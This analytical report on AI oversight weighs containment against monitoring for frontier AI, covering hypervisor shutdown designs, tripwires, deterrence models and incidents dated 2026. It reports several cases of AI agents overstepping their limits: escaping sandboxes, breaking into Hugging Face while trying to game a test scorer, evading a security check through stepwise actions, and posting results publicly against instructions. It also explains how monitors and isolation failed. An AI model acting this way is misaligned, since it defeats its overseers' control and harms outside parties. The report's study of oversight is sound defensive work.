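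Said's examples show that a confined person can do great harm, but not how often this happens, because he picked famous criminals, who are not typical prisoners. He admits that he doesn't know how likely an AI is to do the same. He argues instead that anyone relying on weaker security needs strong reasons to believe it will be good enough, and he thinks none exist. That is a fair demand for a system in the highest risk tier, but it would make little sense for ordinary chatbots, which would be useless in solitary confinement. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face has made part of his argument less speculative, because the agent got out of its test environment by hacking, without bribing or threatening anyone.

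The prison model becomes impractical when an AI system can run as thousands of copies at once. If Anthropic assigned a personal guard to one in a hundred of its roughly 30,000 internal agents, it would have to fill 300 posts around the clock. Even on the generous assumption that a guard could keep up with an agent, that would take about 1,640 people working 1,600 hours a year, more than six times the entire staff of the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025. Limits on an agent's contacts are easier to extend to thousands of copies, because a company can apply the same software settings to each one. Someone still has to check that the settings work, since a mistake in them would affect every copy.

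### Layers of defence and automatic shutdown

Nuclear engineers assume that any single safeguard can fail, so they build several. Metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel holds the tubes, and in most designs a thick concrete building surrounds the vessel. If instruments show the reactor going outside its limits, control rods move into the core automatically and stop the chain reaction. Emergency cooling then removes the remaining heat. Because the operators do not have to diagnose the fault within seconds, a fairly small crew can run a reactor safely. However, a plant also needs engineers, maintenance workers and, in the United States, resident government inspectors.

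In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) cite control rods, emergency cooling and biosafety levels as models for highly advanced AI. They are especially concerned with projects in which AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems, and they propose three kinds of control for them. Developers would train the model to have limited hacking ability and acceptable aims, cut or restrict its connections outside the data centre, and monitor it continuously, partly with other AI systems. No layer has to be perfect, because each can stop some of the failures that get past the others. Thorough human review would be the final check, but it would slow the work to human speed.

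Layers of containment work best when they fail for different reasons. In a hypothetical example, three independent layers each stop nine in ten escape attempts, so one attempt in 1,000 gets through all three. If a shared fault disables all three layers in 2% of attempts, about 21 in 1,000 get through. The shared fault accounts for 20 of those, so adding a fourth layer with the same fault would barely help.

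The 2011 Fukushima disaster showed how several safeguards can fail together. The operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami that followed knocked out most of the backup generators. Without power the cooling failed, and three cores melted. An AI company has a similar weakness if one administrator account controls both the test environment and the alarms, or if the AI that checks an agent's work is a copy of the same model. An overseer with little time should look for such shared weaknesses before counting the layers of protection.

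Automatic shutdown is reliable in a reactor because the physics is known. Engineers can measure temperature, pressure and neutron levels, and they know roughly where danger begins. Nobody can measure how close an AI agent is to deceiving its operators. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nuclear weapons development had a rigorous basis in physics, while AI developers grow their systems and then find out what those systems can do.

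That problem does not rule out automatic shutdown for AI, but it limits which triggers will work well. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) divides tripwires, which stop a system when they detect an anomaly, into semantic and technical ones. Semantic tripwires react to what a system is thinking or planning, such as a plan to deceive, while technical ones react to how it runs, such as code executing where it shouldn't. Technical tripwires are closer to a reactor's instruments because a computer can measure the event directly. But they can only catch behaviour that leaves a measurable trace, and an agent can do harm through a connection it is allowed to use. Babcock and colleagues also warn that developers may ignore or disable a tripwire that seems to give false alarms.

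### Guillotine

Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *Guillotine*, turn the nuclear analogy into a design for a data centre with six levels of isolation. A hypervisor, a program that controls what other software on a machine can reach, is central to the design. The model and the hypervisor would run on separate processors, and the model could not access the hypervisor's memory. Everything going into or out of the model would pass through the hypervisor, which could record it, change it or pause the model.

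| Level | State of the model | What it takes to restore it physically |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Works normally, through channels that the hypervisor controls | Nothing |
| Probation | Has fewer inputs or outputs, or more logging | Nothing |
| Severed | Has no channels, but stays powered so that staff can examine it | Nothing |
| Offline | Has no power, and its cables are disconnected | Reconnecting the cables |
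| Decapitation | As offline, but with the cables damaged | Replacing the cables by hand |
| Immolation | Gone, along with the processors and the equipment around them | A new installation |

Seven administrators would control the isolation levels. Any three could agree to tighten isolation, but loosening it would take five. The system could also tighten it automatically when it detected a problem, but could never loosen it. The hypervisor and the administrators' console would regularly exchange signals, and if either stopped receiving them, the model would go offline.

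These voting rules protect against the kind of corruption that made Guzmán's prison so weak. If a model won over four of the seven administrators, they still could not loosen its isolation, and the other three could tighten it. The protection would fail if the model won over five. The rules also mean that three mistaken or overcautious administrators could take a useful system out of service.

If the EU AI Office filled all seven seats at each of five companies, it would need 35 of the 36 people in the unit that evaluates frontier models. It could get much of the benefit by filling three seats at each company, which would take 15 people. Those three could tighten the isolation without the company's agreement, and the company's four could not loosen it without persuading at least one of them. The 15 could do other work most of the time because the machine can go offline without them. Filling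 these seats with its own staff would also avoid the arrangement at Merial, where the person responsible for safety was also running the business.

Mickens and colleagues propose that the law require the most dangerous models to run on such a system, and that companies following best practice face less legal liability. Regulators could check over a network connection that a live model was running on approved equipment, which would save travel and staff time. They would still have to visit in person, as arms inspectors do, to look for tampering and confirm that the physical switches worked. The motive for the design, as the security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (Schneier, 2025), is that many proposed AI safety policies lack robust technical enforcement.

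Guillotine has two weaknesses as a way of saving staff time. First, it needs a detector to decide when a model is misbehaving, which the paper leaves for others to supply. If the detector misses something, the cables and switches do not help, and if it raises false alarms, staff must spend time on them. Second, the design needs specialised processors and very carefully verified software, so an overseer cannot ask a company to deploy it at short notice. The paper concedes that the machines it discusses did not yet exist and that its account of the dangers was therefore speculative.

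Shutting down an AI system is also less final than the nuclear comparison suggests. Cutting power to a building stops the copies running there, but it does not recall messages an agent has already sent or retrieve files the agent has copied elsewhere. An automatic shutdown is therefore most useful before an agent first contacts the outside world.

### Sealed computers

Earlier researchers started from the simplest form of containment, a computer cut off from all others. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2016) examines how to test an artificial general intelligence, an AI about as capable as a person at most intellectual tasks. Testing such a system before using it might itself be unsafe, because the system could interfere with its test environment, copy itself onto the internet or persuade its operators to do something dangerous. The paper is now mainly of historical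 interest, but AI companies ran into the same problem in 2026, when models got out during evaluations.

In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues explained that disconnecting an AI system from the network makes escape harder but does not protect the test results, the monitoring software or the hardware from interference. They also found that every major product they looked at for isolating programs had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. They recommended combining different kinds of barriers, so that a flaw in one would not open the others, and adding alarms to reveal failed attempts to break through.

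One scheme divides containment into light, medium and heavy according to how much it interferes with the work. Light containment uses convenient tools such as firewalls and virtual machines. Medium containment adds moderate costs, such as for special hardware or for outside supervision that developers test with varied drills. Heavy containment is meant to hold even a superintelligent system, and may limit its output to a few yes-or-no answers or put its data centre somewhere very hard to reach. Most of today's test environments are probably light containment on this scale.

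Few people need direct contact with a sealed system, so even a developer with little staff can screen and train them carefully. Babcock and colleagues add that these people might face extremely clever manipulation. A sensible precaution is to separate the people who read a model's answers from those who can change its restrictions, so that a reader who is fooled cannot let anything out. This takes little extra work where both groups already exist, but it may be impossible in a team of three.

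Heavy containment is too burdensome to be common. The guidelines predict that competing developers will reject it because it would make them fall behind, and that researchers may disable barriers that get in the way of their work. An inspector can look for disabled barriers by asking staff which protections they most often have to work around.

### Usefulness and time

Laboratories and prisons can serve their purpose without letting viruses or prisoners out, and a nuclear plant can supply electricity while keeping its radioactive fuel inside. An AI system is different because its output is both the product and the main source of danger. Limiting a system to ten yes-or-no answers allows only 1,024 different messages, few enough for overseers to consider what each might lead to, but those answers cannot contain a computer program or a summary of a contract. Every additional channel makes the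 system more useful and gives overseers more to check.

Containment therefore fits some uses much better than others. A company testing a new model can often do without a live internet connection, and a model that looks for errors in a fixed collection of code needs no connection at all, but an agent that answers customers' email does need one. An overseer can ask for strict containment during testing, when it burdens the company relatively little and nobody yet knows what the model can do, then rely more on monitoring once the model has customers.

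Few supporters of containment expect it to last forever. Babcock and colleagues call it a tool for testing and developing safer systems, not a long-term solution. Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, thinks long-term secure confinement is unlikely, but hopes his proposals will give researchers "a little more time" to find something better. Supporters also argue that imperfect containment can help, because each closed channel removes some ways of doing harm. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that measures to keep dangerous AI abilities away from terrorists would not stop misuse permanently, but would give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

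Imperfect barriers can still be worthwhile because they buy time, provided that somebody uses it. That time can easily run out, as it did when better models arrived before Anthropic had finished its studies of biological risk. Competition can shorten it further. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep building, but it explains why Mickens and colleagues want containment to be a legal requirement for every developer of the most dangerous models.

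The value of a delay measured in hours rather than years depends on when staff are at work. If an alarm goes off at 5 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looks at it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the remaining barriers have to hold for 64 hours before anyone responds. An alarm that also cuts the system's outside connections starts the response immediately, and staff can investigate on Monday. For a team too small to work nights, that automatic step may be worth more than another layer of containment.

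## Restrictions now placed on frontier AI and how much monitoring they save

The restrictions that companies and the US government imposed on frontier AI in 2026 were much simpler than Guillotine. They limited who could use a model, cut its internet access, paused its training or cancelled its release. All saved some monitoring, but often less than one might expect.

### Limited release

In spring 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking abilities. Its successor, Mythos 5, also goes only to approved organisations, according to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*. The public gets Fable 5, a related model with safeguards against hacking. In September OpenAI similarly restricted access within a single model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports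 that only a small group of testers can use the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra.

Limited release greatly reduces the work of monitoring customers. One examiner working 1,600 hours a year could spend 32 hours on each of 50 approved organisations, but only about 0.03 seconds on each of 200 million members of the public. Someone still has to check that the approved organisations keep their access secure and use it as agreed, and Anthropic is drafting practices for its Mythos 5 partners to follow. Limited release does not reduce the monitoring needed inside the company, where OpenAI's agents escaped in July.

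The main drawback of restricting access, apart from lost sales, is that fewer outsiders can examine the model. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued in April that Anthropic's refusal to release its model publicly made it harder for experts to validate the company's claims. She noted that Anthropic had published no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing security tools. An overseer can reduce this problem by requiring that the approved group include a few independent testers.

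### Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Late in the afternoon of 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it could not determine that evening which customers were foreign nationals.

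According to Enterprise AI World, the order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. RANE (2026) adds that Amazon's report is said to have raised concern in the White House about China's access to Mythos 5. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff.

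While the models were off, nobody had to monitor their users. But a rule based on nationality requires checks of its own, and customers have to do many of them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to find every product that could call the two models, check whether foreign staff or contractors had access through it, and keep records of when access stopped. A restriction takes a lot of work to apply and inspect when it depends on a fact the company doesn't know about its users.

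Anthropic got Fable 5 back online by replacing the shutdown with a much narrower restriction, a classifier trained to screen requests and block the technique in Amazon's report. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a less powerful model. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards also stop some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous. According to company figures in The Free Press Journal, the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Staff therefore still need to look at accounts that trigger the classifier repeatedly. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable for 30 days partly to investigate such cases, a policy that it says has hurt it with customers.

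### Were the government's restrictions excessive?

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI made significant changes before releasing the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both called the government's moves excessive for the safety problems that officials had identified, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

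Anthropic argued that the flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It wrote that the government would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if it recalled every model with such a narrow weakness. The company also complained that it had received only verbal evidence.

The government's public reply had little substance. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). A stronger reply is that officials who have just learned of a bypass can't yet know how far it extends. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a way to defeat such safeguards broadly, and it says hundreds of millions of people had access to the model.

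That reply justifies a halt of a few days while experts test the bypass, but it is a weaker defence of 18 days. According to Anthropic, researchers from CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If so, their findings could have supported restoring access sooner, perhaps with the hacking-related features switched off. The timing seems to have depended more on politics than on testing. Transformer reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

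The companies objected to how the government used its power, but Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair legal process based on technical facts. One critic told CyberScoop that the White House had been "all over the place on AI policy", since the agency that stopped Fable also permits exports of advanced AI chips to China. By July the administration was considering an independent regulator modelled on Finra, the industry-funded body that oversees American brokers. Published criteria would also save staff time, because examiners would know beforehand which tests to run.

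### OpenAI's long-running model

Companies also restricted models that had no public users. In spring 2026 an internal OpenAI model, built to work alone for very long periods, disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. Staff had limited, monitored access to the model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that they saw it behave in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed.

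In one case the model was competing on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. Staff had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they could not post from that environment. The leak did little harm, but OpenAI could not undo it. Although the company soon closed the post, other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

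The model also got around a security check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable on its own. Evaluating one action at a time is a poor way to monitor a system that works for days, so OpenAI paused access. During the pause, there were no staff sessions to monitor, but researchers lost the use of an unusually capable tool.

OpenAI then used the failures to write new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over longer tasks. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. It restored limited access and several weeks later had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

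This evidence is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI chose the cases, graded the results and gave no catch rate. The arrangement also saves specialist time because the person using the model does the first review. That person knows the task best but may be impatient to finish it. An outside examiner could learn a lot by sampling sessions that users allowed to continue after a warning.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

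A much more serious failure happened in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' models run with, to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report describe how both kinds of isolation failed.

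| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and gained internet access during training | One team noticed some of this activity |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network during a test | Investigated an alert and decided not to stop the test |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded a shared internal service | Took it offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed testing |
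| 8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | Did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | Followed up an alert, stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face |

On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents had carried out the break-in.

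Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. Those that joined were most often trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They were wrong about how OpenAI scored the test, so the attack would not have improved their results.

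Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing tasks that nobody can show to be solvable is a restriction that is easy to apply. It would probably have taken away much of the agents' reason to look for outside help, though it would also make the test less useful for finding the upper limit of a model's ability.

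The isolation failed because all the agents could reach the same internal service, which had a connection to the outside. Monitoring failed partly because OpenAI was not running its best monitor, software that reads a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too favourable because the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. The outside investigators did not assess the safeguards.

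Better detection alone might not have prevented the break-in. The June alert came two weeks earlier, and responders traced it to the right test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The leaders handling the early July outage did not understand how significant the agents' messages to each other were. They closed the routes they knew about, and the agents found another within a day after testing resumed. A ban on all outside connections is safer than a list of blocked routes because staff do not have to think of every route.

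After 20 July, OpenAI imposed much broader restrictions. It blocked the test from running and at first denied the affected research environment all outside network access. By 23 July it had shut down work on the family of models mainly responsible and locked away their weights. OpenAI now prohibits high-risk work from reaching the internet, even indirectly, and allows only a service that supplies stored web pages for particular tasks. These limits leave staff fewer connections to understand. But OpenAI also added monitoring. It now monitors, among other things, the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and testing that uses tools, so its total monitoring work probably rose.

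### Paused training and shelved releases

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The company reports significant costs and research delays. A pause eases the shortage of oversight staff because it leaves fewer active systems to watch and lets the engineers who would have been training them work on security. Anthropic had reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy earlier in the year.

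The benefit of a pause depends on what staff do during it. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which its models train, for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as tasks that did not work or that a model could complete by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company froze changes because it was creating environments faster than it could vet them.

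OpenAI had to pause training of its most capable models again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood separately reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the patches by late October.

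A company can also withhold a finished model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Cancelling a release costs the company sales, but it also means there is no new group of customers to monitor. If employees continue to use the model, however, that use needs at least as much monitoring as before.

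### Inspecting the boundary

Anthropic's three incidents happened in an outside organisation's misconfigured test environment, so the models had no barrier to break through. The models were told that they had no internet access, so they may have treated real systems as part of the exercise. In one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran only automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. When it searched its recent internal tests, it found more configuration errors that models had used, though the models had not compromised any outside systems through them. Such errors are evidently common enough that an overseer should not accept a diagram of a test environment as proof that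 the environment is closed.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to check the configuration before every evaluation and to allow no connection except to the model. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second closed environment. A separate program should monitor the test and stop it if the model goes outside the agreed scope.

Inspecting a boundary takes far less time than reading everything that happens inside it. Suppose a company runs 500 evaluations a year, some with thousands of attempts, and checks the boundary for two hours before each evaluation. The checks would take 1,000 hours, or about 0.6 of a working year. Reading each of the 140,000 runs in Anthropic's review for ten minutes would have taken about 23,300 hours, or nearly 15 working years. The saving disappears if the inspection is careless, because then the boundary is open and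 nobody is watching the runs.

On 4 August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's tests. Inspection would not have prevented this, because the configuration was correct and AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. AISI could have either removed that access or run a monitor able to stop the model immediately.

### When to restrict and when to monitor

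An overseer should restrict a system when a single failure would be severe and monitoring would detect it too late. Monitoring is usually the better choice when a restriction would make the system useless.

Whether a monitor prevents harm depends on how quickly staff respond as well as how quickly it raises the alarm. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitor flagging worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff who cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes are expected to pause the work. If both steps take the full time, an hour passes before anything stops, which is the time the long-running model needed to escape its environment. This timetable might well have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which developed over several days. It would be too slow for an agent that could delete a hospital's records in a minute, so either that agent should not have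 permission to delete them or the monitor should block the deletion without waiting for a person.

The case for restriction is strong for hacking tests. Failure can harm outsiders, the tests reward persistence, and most can run without the internet because the target software can sit in the same closed environment. The case for turning off Fable 5 for everyone was much weaker, because this cut off a very large number of people, most of whom were doing nothing dangerous, while a classifier could block the worrying requests and allow the rest.

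The hard cases are systems that need wide access and could also do severe damage. An overseer can often restrict part of such a system and monitor the rest. For example, a research agent could be allowed to read approved websites but not post to them. If even partial limits would make the agent useless, and no monitor could stop a severe failure in time, the company should not run it. This holds even if competitors may release something similar or the company may lose money, because neither makes the monitoring any faster.

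Lifting a restriction also takes staff time. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed most of its paused reinforcement learning, but some high-risk environments had to wait for manual review. If 200 environments were waiting and each review took eight hours, the reviews would occupy one person for a working year.

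## Dividing staff between close and broad monitoring

After restricting the most dangerous systems, an overseer still has to monitor others with a fixed number of staff. They can concentrate on one system or spread out over all of them, and the best division depends on how monitoring is supposed to prevent harm. Examiners who find faults and get them repaired prevent harm directly, and their first hours on a system usually achieve more than later ones. Monitoring can also work by making companies afraid of getting caught, but then the first few hours may achieve nothing unless enough are added to create a serious chance of detection.

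### One dangerous system and nine lesser ones

Suppose an overseer has ten examiners and ten systems. One system could cause 100 units of harm and the other nine could cause 5 each, for a total of 145. Suppose also that *s* examiners working on a system avert a share 1 − e^(−s/2) of its possible harm, so one examiner averts 39%, two avert 63% and five avert 92%. These numbers are invented, but in inspection it is common for each added examiner to achieve less than the one before, because colleagues have already found the easier problems.

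Assigning one examiner to each system averts 57 of the 145. Assigning all ten to the dangerous system averts 99, but the tenth examiner adds only 0.4 of that and would avert about 2 by working full time on one of the other systems. The best division puts about 6.4 examiners on the dangerous system and 0.4 on each of the others, and averts 104.

That division comes from making an extra hour of examination equally useful on every system. With *x* examiners on the dangerous system and *y* on each of the others, extra time averts harm at a rate of 50e^(−x/2) on the dangerous system and 2.5e^(−y/2) on each of the others. The two rates are equal when x − y = 2 ln 20, or about 6. Since x + 9y = 10, *y* is about 0.4.

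Because the gap is six, an overseer should assign the first six examiners to the dangerous system and divide the time of any others equally among all ten systems. The table shows how the best division changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Examiners on the dangerous system | Examiners on each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| 18 examiners instead of ten | 7.2 | 1.2 |
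| Each examiner is twice as effective (share averted is 1 − e^(−s)) | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Each examiner is half as effective (share averted is 1 − e^(−s/4)) | 10 | 0 |

Eighteen full-time examiners would supply the 28,800 hours estimated earlier for the EU AI Office's unit that evaluates frontier models. The last two rows matter more for AI, because nobody has measured how much harm an examiner averts. If frontier systems are very hard to examine, a small office should assign even more of its staff to close monitoring than the original example suggests. Better tools would free some examiners for broad monitoring.

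The formula overstates the benefit of thin coverage because it leaves out the time an examiner needs to learn how a system works before noticing much that is wrong with it. An allocation of 0.4 examiners is 640 hours a year. If the first 400 hours on each system went to learning, covering all ten systems would avert slightly less harm than covering only the dangerous one. The best plan would then be to cover the dangerous system and two others, averting 101. The overseer could choose those two by lottery and leave the other seven to automated checks, which need less preparation time.

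### Allowing for a wrong ranking

These calculations assume that the overseer knows which system is dangerous, but the criteria for ranking systems are imperfect. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the dangerous system is one of the other nine, each equally likely, and that in that case the top-ranked system could cause harm of only 5. The expected harm from the top-ranked system falls to 71.5, and the expected harm from each of the others rises to about 8.2. The best division becomes about 4.9 examiners on the top-ranked system and 0.57 on each of the others.

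This plan averts 83 on average. The earlier division of 6.4 and 0.4 would avert 82, so being somewhat overconfident in the ranking reduces the total only slightly. Putting all ten examiners on one system would avert only 71.

Putting all ten examiners on one system can do much worse than its average result. If the dangerous system is among the other nine, this averts just 5 of the 145. The division of 6.4 and 0.4 averts 30, and the more cautious one averts 39. The calculation also omits a benefit of broad monitoring. An examiner who spends 900 hours a year on a supposedly minor system may realise that it belongs in a higher tier, and the overseer can then move staff to it.

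### Deterring developers

A developer that expects a check may behave better before the check happens. As *Certainty of Punishment* explains, the standard economic model assumes that a company breaks a rule when its expected gain *x* is greater than its expected loss *pT*, where *p* is the probability of detection and *T* is the size of the penalty.

In another invented example, ten developers would each gain 1 by cutting corners on safety and lose 2 if caught. Each complies once the detection probability reaches 0.5. The overseer has enough staff for detection probabilities that add up to 3. If it divides its staff evenly, each developer faces a probability of 0.3 and an expected loss of 0.6, so all ten cut corners. If it concentrates on six developers and tells them they are being monitored, each of the six faces a probability of 0.5 and complies. The other four are unmonitored and still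 cut corners.

Concentration also leaves fewer violations undiscovered. Under the even division, ten violations occur and the overseer catches three on average, leaving seven. Under the concentrated plan, four occur and the overseer catches none. The concentrated plan is therefore better even if the overseer can completely repair every violation it catches. Concentrating further would be a mistake, however, because watching three developers with certainty would deter only those three.

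*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) sets out the reasoning for police. Its opening example has 100 citizens. Half would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people but cannot tell the two kinds apart. If they check at random, everyone has a 50% chance of being checked, so all 50 people inclined to crime commit one. If they announce that they will check only the 50 brown-eyed citizens, and do so, crimes are committed only by the blue-eyed citizens inclined to crime, who number about 25. Choosing whom to check by eye colour makes the threat credible for half the population, even though eye colour is unrelated to crime in this example.

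Eeckhout and colleagues prove that an agency trying to minimise crime in a population whose members it cannot tell apart almost never needs more than two levels of checking. An agency that gains staff should then enlarge the closely watched group and keep the level of checking within it the same. In the developer example, raising the sum of the detection probabilities from 3 to 3.5 would bring a seventh developer up to 0.5. For deterrence, an AI office that hires more people should usually use them to watch another company closely, rather than add them to the companies it already watches closely.

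Concentrating works in the developer example because all ten developers have the same gain, so each is deterred once the chance of detection reaches 0.5, and raising it further adds nothing. If the gains were spread evenly between 0 and 2, either division would deter three developers on average. If eight developers gained 0.5 and two gained 1.5, the even division would deter all eight with the smaller gain, while concentrating on six chosen at random would deter about five. Concentration is therefore the right choice when most companies face a similar, strong temptation. Competing frontier developers may well face one, since each could gain time on the same rivals by skipping the same tests, but nobody outside the companies knows how much that time is worth to them.

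An overseer should leave a margin for that uncertainty. If the true gain were 1.2 instead of 1, a detection probability of 0.5 would deter none of the six developers. Raising it to 0.6 for five developers would deter all five whether the gain was 1 or 1.2. Detection may also have diminishing returns, as in the first example. If one examiner gives a detection probability of 0.3 and each additional one adds less, ten examiners can raise only five developers to 0.5, but the even division deters none.

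### Raising the penalty instead

A larger penalty can remove the need to concentrate staff. If each developer lost 4 when caught instead of 2, dividing staff evenly would give each an expected loss of 1.2, and all ten would comply. Doubling the staff would have the same effect by raising each detection probability to 0.6, but a larger penalty costs the overseer almost nothing.

For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be €600 million. If the developer gained €300 million by breaking a rule, the ratio of gain to penalty would be the same as in the example, and the AI Office would need a detection probability of 0.5. If it gained €700 million, the fine would not deter it even if detection were certain, so the Office would have to rely on its power to bar a model from the market or on restrictions it can check directly.

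To be deterred, companies also have to believe that violations will be penalized. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine for breaking water-pollution rules reduced the violation rate across an American state by about two-thirds in the following year, largely because other plants took notice. An additional inspection had a small effect by comparison, and non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. An overseer with no record of fines might therefore deter more violations by completing one good case than by opening several new inspections. However, the finding applies to places that already had regular inspections, and an office cannot build a case without evidence from examiners.

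### Announcing or hiding the checks

Concentrating monitoring on the six developers deters them only if they know they are on the list. If the overseer keeps the list secret, each of the ten developers knows only that it has a six in ten chance of facing a 0.5 probability of detection. Its overall probability of detection is then 0.3, which is too low to deter it, so all ten cut corners even though the staff do the same work. With a penalty of 4, secrecy would work well, because a probability of 0.3 would be enough to deter all ten.

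Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, makes this argument about school exams, comparing them to the policing of speeding drivers. A teacher can announce exactly what an exam will cover or say only that it could cover anything in the syllabus. Lazear finds that incentives should be concentrated on people who find the effort hard, so pupils who struggle to learn should know exactly what will be tested. Otherwise, the chance that any one topic comes up may be too small to make studying it worthwhile. For pupils who learn easily, leaving the topics open works better because it gets them to study everything.

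An overseer faces the same choice within a single company. If it can check only six of a developer's 20 safety commitments this year and announces which six, the developer will probably honour those and neglect the other 14. Announcing them makes sense if honouring a commitment is expensive and the penalty is weak. If the penalty is strong, the overseer should keep secret which commitments it will check. It should also keep secret the details of any test of a model's capabilities, since a developer could train the model on them and make the result meaningless.

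Lazear's scheme leaves the rest of the syllabus untested. Eeckhout and colleagues object that this is usually worse than telling pupils that the rest is less likely to be tested. The same objection applies to leaving the four developers outside the closely watched group unchecked. An occasional check takes little staff time and might deter a developer that has little to gain from breaking the rules.

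Eeckhout and colleagues also tested their theory on radar controls in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders, which produced 206,146 speeding tickets between 2000 and mid-2003. The police announced in newspapers, on the radio and online which section of motorway they would check in a given six-hour period. They did not say which direction they would check, and they hid the machine, because drivers would otherwise slow down only near it. An AI overseer could similarly tell a company that it will get close monitoring this year without saying which files or test environments examiners will open, or when.

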